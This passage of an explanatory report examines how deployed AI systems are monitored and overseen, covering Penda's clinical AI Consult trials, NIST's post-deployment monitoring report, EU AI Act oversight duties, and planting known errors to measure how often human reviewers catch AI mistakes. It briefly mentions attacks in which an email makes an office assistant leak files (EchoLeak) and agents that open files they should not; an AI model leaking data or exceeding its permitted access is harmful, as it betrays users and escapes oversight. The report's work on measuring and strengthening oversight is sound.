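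### Fewer errors in the notes

For that assessment, 108 doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. In the main study period, after Penda had begun its coaching, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. During the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and either could have been due to chance.

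These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that, by this fairly strict standard, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

The reviewers' ratings also give some support to the left-in-red measure as a sign of worse care. The reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment section ended red and 54% where it ended yellow, but still in 34% where it ended green. Errors in the choice of tests did not clearly vary with the colour.

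Reviewers judged only what the clinician had written down. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and a fuller record can make the same care look better. Longer notes cannot fully explain the better results, because reviewers also found fewer wrong prescriptions. Still, pairs of doctors who reviewed the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error. Visits with AI Consult also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

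When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference was not statistically significant, and only about 40% of patients answered.

Two deaths illustrate the risk of clinicians not seeing alerts. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the silent group, where the software recorded red alerts but did not display them. An infant with low oxygen died early in the rollout after seeing a clinician who did have the tool. The model had recommended oxygen, but red alerts were not yet reliably visible, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The review of safety reports found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

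Seventeen of the paper's 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, helped analyse it and chose the reviewing doctors. It also used its website to promote the reductions in errors. Blinding the reviewers was a good safeguard against bias, but a more independent test was desirable.

### The later randomised trial

That test began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

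Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%), but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The adjustment probably reversed the difference because the groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish any benefit. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

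A modest benefit would have been hard to detect. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which is a large effect to expect when 98% of patients recover without trouble anyway. Many clinicians in the control group had also probably used AI Consult a few weeks earlier and may have kept some of the habits they learned from it. The quality of the notes did improve again, and an expert panel was more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group.

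The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians still often did not fully follow good advice. They followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's decision about how far to follow the advice was not justified in 71.6% of cases.

The trial added no incentives to use the tool, because its aim was to measure ordinary use. The coached clinicians' patients did not report significantly better health either, so the two studies do not show that more coaching would have produced healthier patients. The studies do support the claim that the tool improves what clinicians record and decide, but that any effect on patients' recovery over two weeks is likely to be small.

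Individual patients may still benefit a great deal. A clinical officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would have missed "on any other day". A specialist confirmed the defect. One case like this would hardly change the failure rate among thousands of patients with coughs and fevers.

This trial was more independent than the first study. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, although OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. Two authors, Korom and Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda.

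### What Penda could measure and a chatbot company cannot

Penda could find its problem because the alert and the clinician's response were in the same record. A company that runs a public chatbot can see that the model recommended an ambulance, but usually not whether anybody called one. The company could ask a sample of users what they intend to do and compare their answers with the advice. This would give it something like Penda's left-in-red rate, and it could then test whether a shorter answer or a clearer warning lowers that rate.

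The other loss in the Oxford trial, from symptoms that users left out, would not show up this way. If a user never mentions a stiff neck, a tension headache may look like a good answer. To detect missing symptoms, a company needs to get the facts from another source. It could give volunteers written scenarios, as Bean and colleagues did, or, with patients' consent, compare conversations with the diagnoses that doctors made later.

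## Monitoring after release: the NIST report and the EU rules

Penda's managers discovered that clinicians were leaving alerts unresolved by tracking a figure they had chosen in advance. Most organisations that use AI have no agreed list of figures to track. Post-deployment monitoring, which means measuring an AI system and its use after release, is a new practice with few standards. A March 2026 NIST report lists the difficulties. The European Union has made monitoring and human oversight legal duties for some systems, although it has postponed several of these duties.

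Neither NIST nor the EU expressly requires anyone to measure what share of errors reviewers catch. An organisation can measure this fairly cheaply by planting known errors among the outputs they review.

### How NIST gathered its evidence

The report, NIST AI 800-4, comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 attendees from federal agencies, another had 26 experts from companies, universities and civil society, and the third had 157 attendees from a consortium that NIST runs. These figures add up to 216, but the report gives a total of more than 250. Staff worked from notes rather than recordings, so the report's anonymous quotations are approximate.

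Rao and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers. They began with 23 and found the rest by following references and taking suggestions from workshop attendees, with a cutoff of June 2025. Each paper had to describe a real case of monitoring or improve the methods for it. The team sorted statements from the workshops and papers by subject and separated gaps (neglected topics) from barriers (known obstacles).

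The result is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult. It does not measure how well any organisation monitors its systems, and the problem people mention most often may not be the most harmful.

### Six categories of monitoring

The NIST report divides monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The examples in the last column come from the cases in earlier sections, not from NIST.

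| Category | NIST's question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Whether a diagnostic aid is still as accurate as it was in validation |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | How long a clinic's assistant takes to respond at busy times |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | How often users approve a dangerous command |
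| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Whether an email can make an office assistant leak files |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether a driverless car stops for school buses |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether doctors across a health service lose skills |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. Copilot's confidential-email fault belongs under functionality, compliance and security because it was a coding error, broke customers' policies and weakened a defence against attackers. If a company gives each category to a separate team, each team may assume that another is watching for such a fault.

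### The main gaps and barriers

Developers can compare a model's answers with an answer key before release, but they usually have no key afterwards. According to a digital health paper quoted by Rao and colleagues, correct answers are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" once a system is in use. A mammography programme, for example, may not learn that it missed a cancer until a year or two later. Late or missing answers also make it hard to detect drift, a gradual change in a system's data or performance. Workshop attendees asked whether organisations had even recorded a baseline, and wanted thresholds at which a departure from it would trigger a review.

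The information that does exist is scattered. A model's developer may not know how customers use the model unless they report back, and customers can't see its training data or internals. Employees may also use AI tools through personal accounts that their employer can't monitor. Within one product, records may be spread across several services that log events differently.

Incident reports could fill some of these gaps, but there is no central place to send them, and each public database uses its own criteria. Attendees complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. For example, most of the reports of school bus violations came from Austin, where the buses happened to carry cameras.

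Companies also have weak incentives to monitor their systems. Monitoring costs money, qualified staff are scarce, and customers may not pay extra for it. Publishing a fault may expose a company to legal claims. One attendee described waiting months for permission to run a field study that was exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. Vendors also add features faster than their customers can work out how to monitor them.

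Rao and colleagues discuss the human in the loop mostly as a problem of capacity. People may be too slow to review a fast system at scale, and employing them makes the system more expensive. Those limits are real, but in the experiments described in earlier sections, people missed errors even when they had time to look.

### Are human factors underexplored?

Rao and colleagues suggest that human-factors monitoring may be "relatively underexplored". Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while the reverse was true of security. Human factors also had the widest range of challenges.

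The evidence for this is thin. The workshop figures count individual comments, while the literature figures count papers with at least one relevant passage, so a paper entirely about users counts the same as one that mentions them in a sentence. The range of challenges is also only slightly wider than for functionality, with six items against five.

The way the team chose its papers also matters, because a search for work on monitoring deployed AI would tend to miss decades of research on automation bias, much of it about cockpits and control rooms. Rao and colleagues quote a warning that useful research may exist under other names. A safer conclusion is that researchers know a fair amount about why people stop checking machines, but organisations have few established ways to measure this behaviour in the AI products they use.

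The report's section on human factors lists five gaps and one barrier:

- Feedback between people and systems. Users change their behaviour in response to a system, and developers change the system in response to users. Attendees thought the field paid too little attention to this loop. Comparing results from before and after release would help developers to design more realistic tests.
- Intent and perception. Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to study patterns across conversations, cannot establish for certain why a user made a request. Similarly, a record that someone pressed "approve" does not reveal whether they had read the prompt.
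- Interaction and behaviour. One attendee asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning changes in how people behave as they use these systems. Others wanted to monitor designs that flatter users or lead them to treat software as a person.
- The characteristics of users. A mistake may matter more if the user is a child or a doctor, but the organisation has to find out who its users are without identifying them.
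- Telemetry, the data that software automatically records about its own use. Attendees thought organisations could learn more from it. If a user approves a 20-line command in half a second, for example, they can't have read it. A slow approval is harder to interpret, because the user may have been making coffee.
- The burden of collecting feedback, which is the one barrier. People tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy.

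High satisfaction would not settle the matter either, as the Oxford trial of medical chatbots showed.

The six items do not include how often a human reviewer catches an AI system's errors. The closest the report comes is a workshop comment about tracking "joint human-AI performance" over time, which it quotes as an example of the category. The omission is probably the most important one for an organisation that relies on human review as a safeguard.

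### Logs and privacy

Fuller logs would make many of these problems easier to solve. If a chatbot gives somebody dangerous advice, an investigator can use the whole conversation to find where the model went wrong. But the same log contains the user's symptoms, and perhaps their fears about a marriage or a job. Meta's labellers similarly saw inside people's homes because the material they reviewed included private scenes.

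Removing names does not solve this. According to research on AI agents cited by Rao and colleagues, timestamps and details of activity could help an outsider identify a user. For example, a log without names might record a question about a staff member's rare illness, sent at 3 a.m. from a clinic with one night nurse. Anyone who knows the clinic can guess who asked. Automatic filters also have gaps. A study of chatbot conversations found that software for detecting personal information mostly missed the sensitive content in sexually explicit stories.

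Privacy also limits who can examine a fault. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing. An outside evaluator may therefore have to rely on the company's account of what happened. The logs also give attackers more data to steal.

Privacy law can also give organisations a reason to monitor. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training text on European law, explains that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must manage risks to people's data for as long as they process it. If a system becomes less accurate after release, the organisation responsible must take steps to protect the people affected, which it can't do without records that would show the decline. The safeguards the GDPR requires also depend on the likelihood and severity of harm, so a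 hospital may have a better case for detailed logs than a company whose AI assistant summarises meetings.

Aggregated analysis partly addresses the privacy risk of monitoring. Software sorts conversations into groups and reports how common each group is, so that staff can study patterns without reading what individuals wrote. Rao and colleagues give Clio as an example. Other monitoring tools keep detailed data inside the developer's or customer's organisation and depend on separate safeguards there. Clio's developers describe a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off", in which analysis that reveals less about individuals also reveals less about individual faults.

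In a hypothetical example, an assistant has a million conversations, each with a different user, and the analysis conceals any group of fewer than 50 people. Staff will see a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000, because it produces a group of 1,000 people, but they won't see a dangerous error in drug doses that affects one in 50,000, because that group has only 20. Lowering the threshold to ten would reveal the error, but a person is easier to recognise in a group of ten than in a group of 50.

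Totals also rarely explain a fault. Penda's staff had to watch clinicians at work to learn why they left alerts unresolved. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* recommends combining automated tools with close study of the cases they identify. An organisation could rely on totals most of the time and open individual records only after a user complains or a figure crosses a threshold. A few named staff would have access and would delete the records afterwards.

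European law now contains a model for such exceptions. Since July 2026, more organisations have been able to use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias in AI systems. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends. The permission covers only bias, so a company cannot use it to read conversations for other faults, but the same conditions would suit other kinds of monitoring.

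### Measuring detection with planted errors

Organisations can measure how well people check an AI system without reading any customer's data. Airports have long done something similar with the staff who watch X-ray screens. Real weapons are so rare that a screener might not see one in years, so software occasionally adds a fake image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The screener flags the bag or lets it pass, and the software then reveals the test. The airport records how many of these fake threats its staff catch.

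The same method works for AI outputs:

1. An expert writes outputs that contain errors of the kinds that matter, such as a wrong dose or a command that deletes the wrong folder.
2. Software mixes them into the ordinary queue at unpredictable times.
3. The reviewer accepts or rejects each one, without knowing which are tests.
4. The software stops any planted error that the reviewer accepts, then tells the reviewer about it.
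5. The organisation records the share caught.

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a one-off version of this method.

If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the measured detection rate is 60%. Another 100 errors would probably give a slightly different result, and the usual formula for a 95% margin of error, where *d* is the measured rate and *n* the number planted, is:

**margin of error = 1.96 × √(*d* × (1 − *d*) / *n*)**

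With *d* = 0.6 and *n* = 100, this gives 0.096, or about 10 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Detection rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% | About 30 points |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | About 10 points |
| 400 | 240 | 60% | About 5 points |
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | About 3 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many errors. A hundred are enough to show that a team's detection rate is far below 95%, but ten per person are far too few for ranking individuals. If the team caught 60 of 100 one month and 50 of 100 the next, the drop could easily be chance. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, so the organisation would learn much less from 20 copies each of five errors than from 100 different ones.

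The organisation can also use the detection rate to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 outputs in a month and find 30 errors. If they catch 60% of errors, there were probably about 50, so they missed about 20. They would have missed about 13 at a detection rate of 70%, and 30 at 50%. These estimates are rough, but the organisation can make them without knowing the correct answer for each of the 10,000 outputs.

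Alternatively, an expert can re-check a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted. This finds real errors rather than invented ones, but slowly. If 10,000 accepted outputs contain 20 errors, re-checking 1,000 of them would find only about two.

### What planting costs and how it can mislead

The extra reviewing takes little time. At three minutes per output, 100 planted errors add five hours to the 500 hours needed to review 10,000 real outputs in a month. Writing the errors is more expensive, because someone with medical knowledge has to make them convincing.

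The greatest danger is that a planted error has real consequences. A false prescription must never reach a pharmacy, however the reviewer responds. Anthropic avoided this problem by changing the command shown to testers but not the one that ran. A driverless taxi company could send remote workers a recorded scene instead of a question from a car on the road. It would need to suspend the tests during a blackout so that workers could focus on real questions.

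Tests also change how reviewers feel about their work. They are a form of workplace surveillance, so they partly move the loss of privacy from customers to employees. If managers punish misses, reviewers will protect themselves by rejecting more. Somebody who rejected 60% of all outputs at random would also catch about 60% of planted errors, so the organisation also needs to count how often reviewers reject correct outputs.

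The measured catch rate can be too high because planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones, the 30 real errors they found came from a total of about 100. About 70 therefore got through, rather than the 20 implied by the 60% rate. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the style of whoever writes the tests. Basing tests on errors that once got past a reviewer makes the tests more realistic, but still leaves out errors that nobody has found.

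Planting errors also makes errors more common. In the example, 50 of 10,000 real outputs (0.5%) are wrong, and adding 100 planted errors raises the share to about 1.5%. The studies of data labellers found that people miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so reviewers may perform better during a month of testing than they usually do. If the tests never stop, this becomes an advantage, because the extra attention also helps reviewers catch real errors. The measured rate then applies only while the organisation keeps planting errors.

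Some errors leave nothing for a reviewer to see. If a company planted leaks like EchoLeak as a test, its employees would probably detect none of them. That result would be useful because the company would learn that it needs a technical safeguard instead of relying on its employees.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems. The Act divides these duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as selecting job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do.

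| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Start date in the amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign suitable people to oversee the system, and monitor it | The same dates |
| 72 | Provider | Monitor the system after it goes on the market | 2 August 2026 |
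| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 |

Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, according to Holistic AI's *Article 14*. The provider may build the safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, the person overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, intervene, and stop the system.

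Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and tell the provider about serious incidents. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, so the Act does not fully resolve the conflict between logging and privacy.

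Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data about the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 covers incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must normally report such an incident within 15 days of learning about it, and sooner if somebody has died.

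### Which duties apply now

The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act on 27 July. It postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 14 and 26. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter and were not postponed, so they took effect on the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives the same date for both articles.

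It is less clear whether Articles 72 and 73 bind many companies yet. Both apply to high-risk systems, but the amendments also postponed most of the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Under Article 111(2), which was also amended, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the postponed rules start is subject to the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts a system on sale today from Articles 72 and 73. The amended text leaves unclear how the exemption fits with the August start date, so a cautious provider would begin monitoring now.

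Under the exemption, once one unit of a system is lawfully on the market, the provider can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design stays the same. A diagnostic aid that goes on sale in early 2027 could remain outside Article 14 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The amendments also softened two related duties. The Commission no longer has to set a binding template for Article 72 monitoring plans. It must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, more than a year after the article's start date. This lets providers fit their plans to their own organisations, but their results will be harder to compare. Organisations also no longer have to ensure that staff who use AI understand it sufficiently. They must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee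 any particular level. This duty already applies, and it covers ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones.

Even when all four articles are in force, they will not cover most of the cases in earlier sections. A diagnostic aid for hospitals would often be high-risk, but a general coding agent, an office assistant or a pair of smart glasses usually would not, unless somebody supplied it for a listed use. Driverless cars come under separate vehicle legislation. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules for such sectors, so similar duties may later apply to driverless cars.

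### Do these duties make oversight real?

The EU rules place duties on providers and employers, which matters because users can be blamed for approving a coding agent's command even when the prompt hid what it would do. Article 14 makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for designing it so that people can actually oversee it. Article 26 requires the employer to give the overseer authority and support, so an employer could not simply assign oversight to someone who already has a full workload.

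Monitoring by the provider can also reveal patterns that no single user could see. If 50 hospitals each have one similar failure a year, each hospital may treat its own as an isolated event, while the provider receives 50 reports. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that should help authorities find such patterns, and as a way to hold providers accountable.

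Critics reply that the law assumes an attentive person. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, overstates the problem by complaining that nobody says how to carry out or enforce the oversight requirement, or who the person should be. The Act provides for fines, the Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published one on human oversight. McClune's example of what can go wrong is more persuasive. According to 404 Media, several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs because they had used AI to grade the model's answers, each of which a person had, on paper, checked.

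The requirements mostly concern what goes into oversight, such as training, authority and suitable design. None of these guarantees that the person will notice an error, as the heart-sound experiment showed even for people with medical training. Article 14 also mentions awareness of automation bias, but this is weak protection too, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias.

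*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a discussion platform hosted by the Commission, distinguishes a record that oversight took place from evidence of what it involved. It asks whether an organisation could show, six months after a decision, what the clinician had seen and which version of the model had produced the recommendation. Such records would help investigators but would require more logging of patients' data, and they still would not prove that anybody was paying attention. For example, a complete record of Anthropic's tester experiment would mostly show people approving a clearly dangerous command.

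Incident reports have a similar gap. If a reviewer approves a dangerous command that happens to do no damage, the provider need not report it, because it is not a serious incident. A provider also cannot report a missed diagnosis that nobody has discovered. A low number of reports could mean that people are catching the system's errors, that the system makes few errors, or that errors are going unnoticed.

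Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system *effectively*, and an authority could reasonably ask a provider for evidence of that. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch, together with the share of correct outputs they reject, would be more direct evidence than training certificates or a log of approvals. The Commission could ask for both figures in its monitoring template, due by September 2027. The template will be voluntary, but it would give hospitals and other buyers a standard set of results to request.

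## What developers measure and publish

To learn how often people catch a product's errors, a hospital or company depends mostly on what the developer chooses to measure and publish. Critics argue that developers favour figures on model performance and neglect what happens once people use the model. A count of research papers and a survey of AI agents both support this criticism, though less strongly than their most quoted figures suggest.

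### What company researchers study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six US universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They searched OpenAlex, a public research database, for terms such as "language model", and added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

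To find work on safety and reliability, Strauss and colleagues first kept papers that used words such as "risk", "privacy" or "testing". They then used an OpenAI model to filter out about two-thirds of these, which left 1,178, and to assign each paper to one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. They divided credit for joint papers among institutions by number of authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

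The companies' safety papers clustered in two categories, testing and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). In Strauss and colleagues' analysis, two AI models classified about 15% to 35% of the testing papers as dealing substantively with use after release, for example through user studies or live monitoring, but both models left many papers unclassified. Strauss and colleagues give no figure for the share of all the safety papers that dealt with the period before deployment.

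The most quoted figure is 4%, the share of the companies' generative AI papers that mentioned one of eight high-risk subjects, such as medicine, finance or misinformation (67 of 1,527, after papers were divided among institutions). The universities' share was 6% (217 of 3,578). The AI Disclosures Project's own summary, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), says the other 96% of the companies' "safety" outputs address only pre-deployment concerns.

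The 1,527 papers cover all generative AI research, and only 255 of them were about safety. The count sorts papers by subject keywords, not by whether the research took place before or after release. It would therefore include a laboratory benchmark of hospital questions in the 4% but leave out a field study of programmers approving dangerous commands, which would match none of the keywords.

Counting papers also misses research that companies don't publish. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that it may be holding work back for competitive reasons. A fall in papers could therefore mean less research or just less sharing. Strauss and colleagues also excluded product announcements, where Anthropic published its figures on permission prompts, and system cards, in which companies report a model's safety tests. A peer-reviewed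 version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), uses the same sample, which predates most of the studies of live use in earlier sections.

### What agent developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It records 45 pieces of information about each from public sources and developers' corrections, but does not test the agents' behaviour.

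| What the developer had published | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| Some information about outside testing | 7 |
| A system card for the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |

The AI Agent Index website gives the same figures for safety tests: 25 agents with no internal results and 23 with no information about outside testing. Staufer and colleagues found documented outside testing for only three agents.

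The difference between nine and five is modest, and most developers published neither kind of result. The missing entries are better evidence of an imbalance. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 56% of the entries on safety and social impact (135 of 240), compared with 17% of all entries (227 of 1,350). The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found ample information about capabilities and little about safety.

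A missing entry does not prove that a developer ran no tests. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. HubSpot, which sells agents for sales and marketing, hired an outside firm to test the agents' security but published neither the methods nor the results, so its customers know that a test took place but not what it covered.

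Openness can also make a developer look worse than less open competitors if buyers simply count incidents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and was also one of eight agents with known security incidents or concerns. (The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives the number of such agents as five, but the paper names eight.)

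eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* describes a more recent assessment with a similar limitation. Experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and the companies' survey answers rather than auditing products in use.

### Testing a model without its user

Most tests leave out the user, so even a developer that publishes every test result can miss failures that appear after deployment. In the Oxford trial, for example, chatbots tested alone named a relevant condition far more often than people using them did.

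Many tests also leave out much of the product, such as an agent's tools and permissions. HubSpot's customers fill in part of their agents' instructions and decide which actions need approval. HubSpot can't test every combination its customers might create, and the customers can't inspect the model.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that imperfect agents can still be useful when a person reviews their work. For example, they think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be useful as an assistant but would be unacceptable working alone. Its usefulness as an assistant depends on how many failures the reviewer catches. If the reviewer caught 39% of them, the rate Dissanayake and colleagues measured for planted coding defects, about six tasks in every 100 would still go wrong.

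### What an average hides

An average success rate doesn't show whether failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. The first always completes the same 60 of 100 tasks and fails the other 40. The second completes every task on three attempts out of five. A user can learn which of the first agent's tasks to check, but has to check all of the second agent's.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by repeating each task:

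**consistency = average across tasks of (2*p* − 1)²**

Here *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.04.

Researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, with five attempts at each task. Newer models were substantially more accurate, but their consistency remained low and their overall reliability improved only a little. The newer models broke fewer safety rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before changing a booking, and most violations were low or moderate in severity.

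Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also says that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. It recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task, since it may reach the right result after opening files it shouldn't have.

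A sufficiently rare failure may never appear in testing. If each use has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is:

**chance of no failures = (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

A developer that sees no failures in 3,000 tests can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because a system with that rate would still have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing every test. At a million uses a day, that limit allows up to about 1,000 failures a day. After *n* tests with no failures, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*.

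| Tests with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero. But if it were 1 in 1,000 and users caught 60% of the failures, they would still miss 400 a day.

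Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers typically test with hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. They propose a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test:

1. Estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that does so once in 100 attempts would usually pass a single test.
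2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a trend to show how the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows.
4. Extend the trend to the number of queries expected after release.

One study used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful as an early warning, but if one predicts 100 failures, the true number could be ten or 1,000. The study tested models from 2024, and its method assumes that real queries resemble the test queries.

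Neither calculation accounts for failures that happen together, as when Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests during the San Francisco blackout. A daily average hides such a surge, and a benchmark that runs one case at a time doesn't produce one.

### Harm without a wrong output

Measures of output accuracy miss failures in which every output is correct, such as the Copilot leaks and the exposure of private recordings to Meta's contractors. Similarly, Waymo's injury rate doesn't count cases where its cars block fire engines.

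Reduced attention also causes no wrong output until the system makes a mistake. A programmer who has stopped reading permission prompts will have a perfect record on any day when the agent proposes nothing harmful. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. They argue that each satisfactory use can increase reliance, while serious failures may be too rare to correct it. The gap may then go unnoticed until a serious mistake.

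To detect these problems, a developer needs figures that do not depend on wrong outputs, such as how many private recordings reviewers see or how many planted errors they catch.

### Measuring whether people can notice and undo errors

In July 2026, Kasneci and Kasneci proposed judging a deployed system by whether its errors remain "visible, contestable, containable, and recoverable". Suppose a coding agent deletes the wrong folder. The error is visible if the user finds out, and contestable if the user can challenge what the agent did. It is containable if the damage stays within one project, and recoverable if there is a backup.

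A system with more errors can be safer by this standard. In a hypothetical example, one agent makes 30 errors in 1,000 tasks, and the user notices and reverses each one within a minute. Another agent makes ten errors in 1,000 tasks, but the user discovers them months later, after the backups have expired. The second agent scores higher on the release metric, at 99% compared with 97%.

Kasneci and Kasneci group their suggested indicators by type of hazard. The table groups some of them by the four properties instead and adds a difficulty with each indicator.

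| Property | Indicator | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Share of planted errors that reviewers detect | Real errors may be harder to spot |
| Contestable | How often reviewers override or escalate safety-critical recommendations | Rejecting good advice also raises the figure |
| Containable | Later changes that follow from each mistaken use of a tool | Tracing them requires detailed logs |
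| Recoverable | Average time to detect an error and recover from it | Errors that nobody finds are missing |

They also recommend introducing controlled faults into realistic workflows to see whether the whole organisation responds. For example, a hospital could feed mismatched images to a test copy of its diagnostic aid and time how long staff take to report the problem and switch to another method. Unlike planting errors for a single reviewer, this also tests whether anyone acts on the reviewer's report.

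Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that the indicators are "illustrative rather than universally validated", and that collecting them may burden reviewers or conflict with privacy. Some indicators are also ambiguous, as Claude Code's 97% approval rate was.

In one study, Penda's left-in-red rate, a related measure, fell and clinicians' notes contained fewer errors, but patients' recovery did not clearly improve. Even a useful indicator of oversight may therefore be a poor guide to the final outcome.

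### The case for benchmarks

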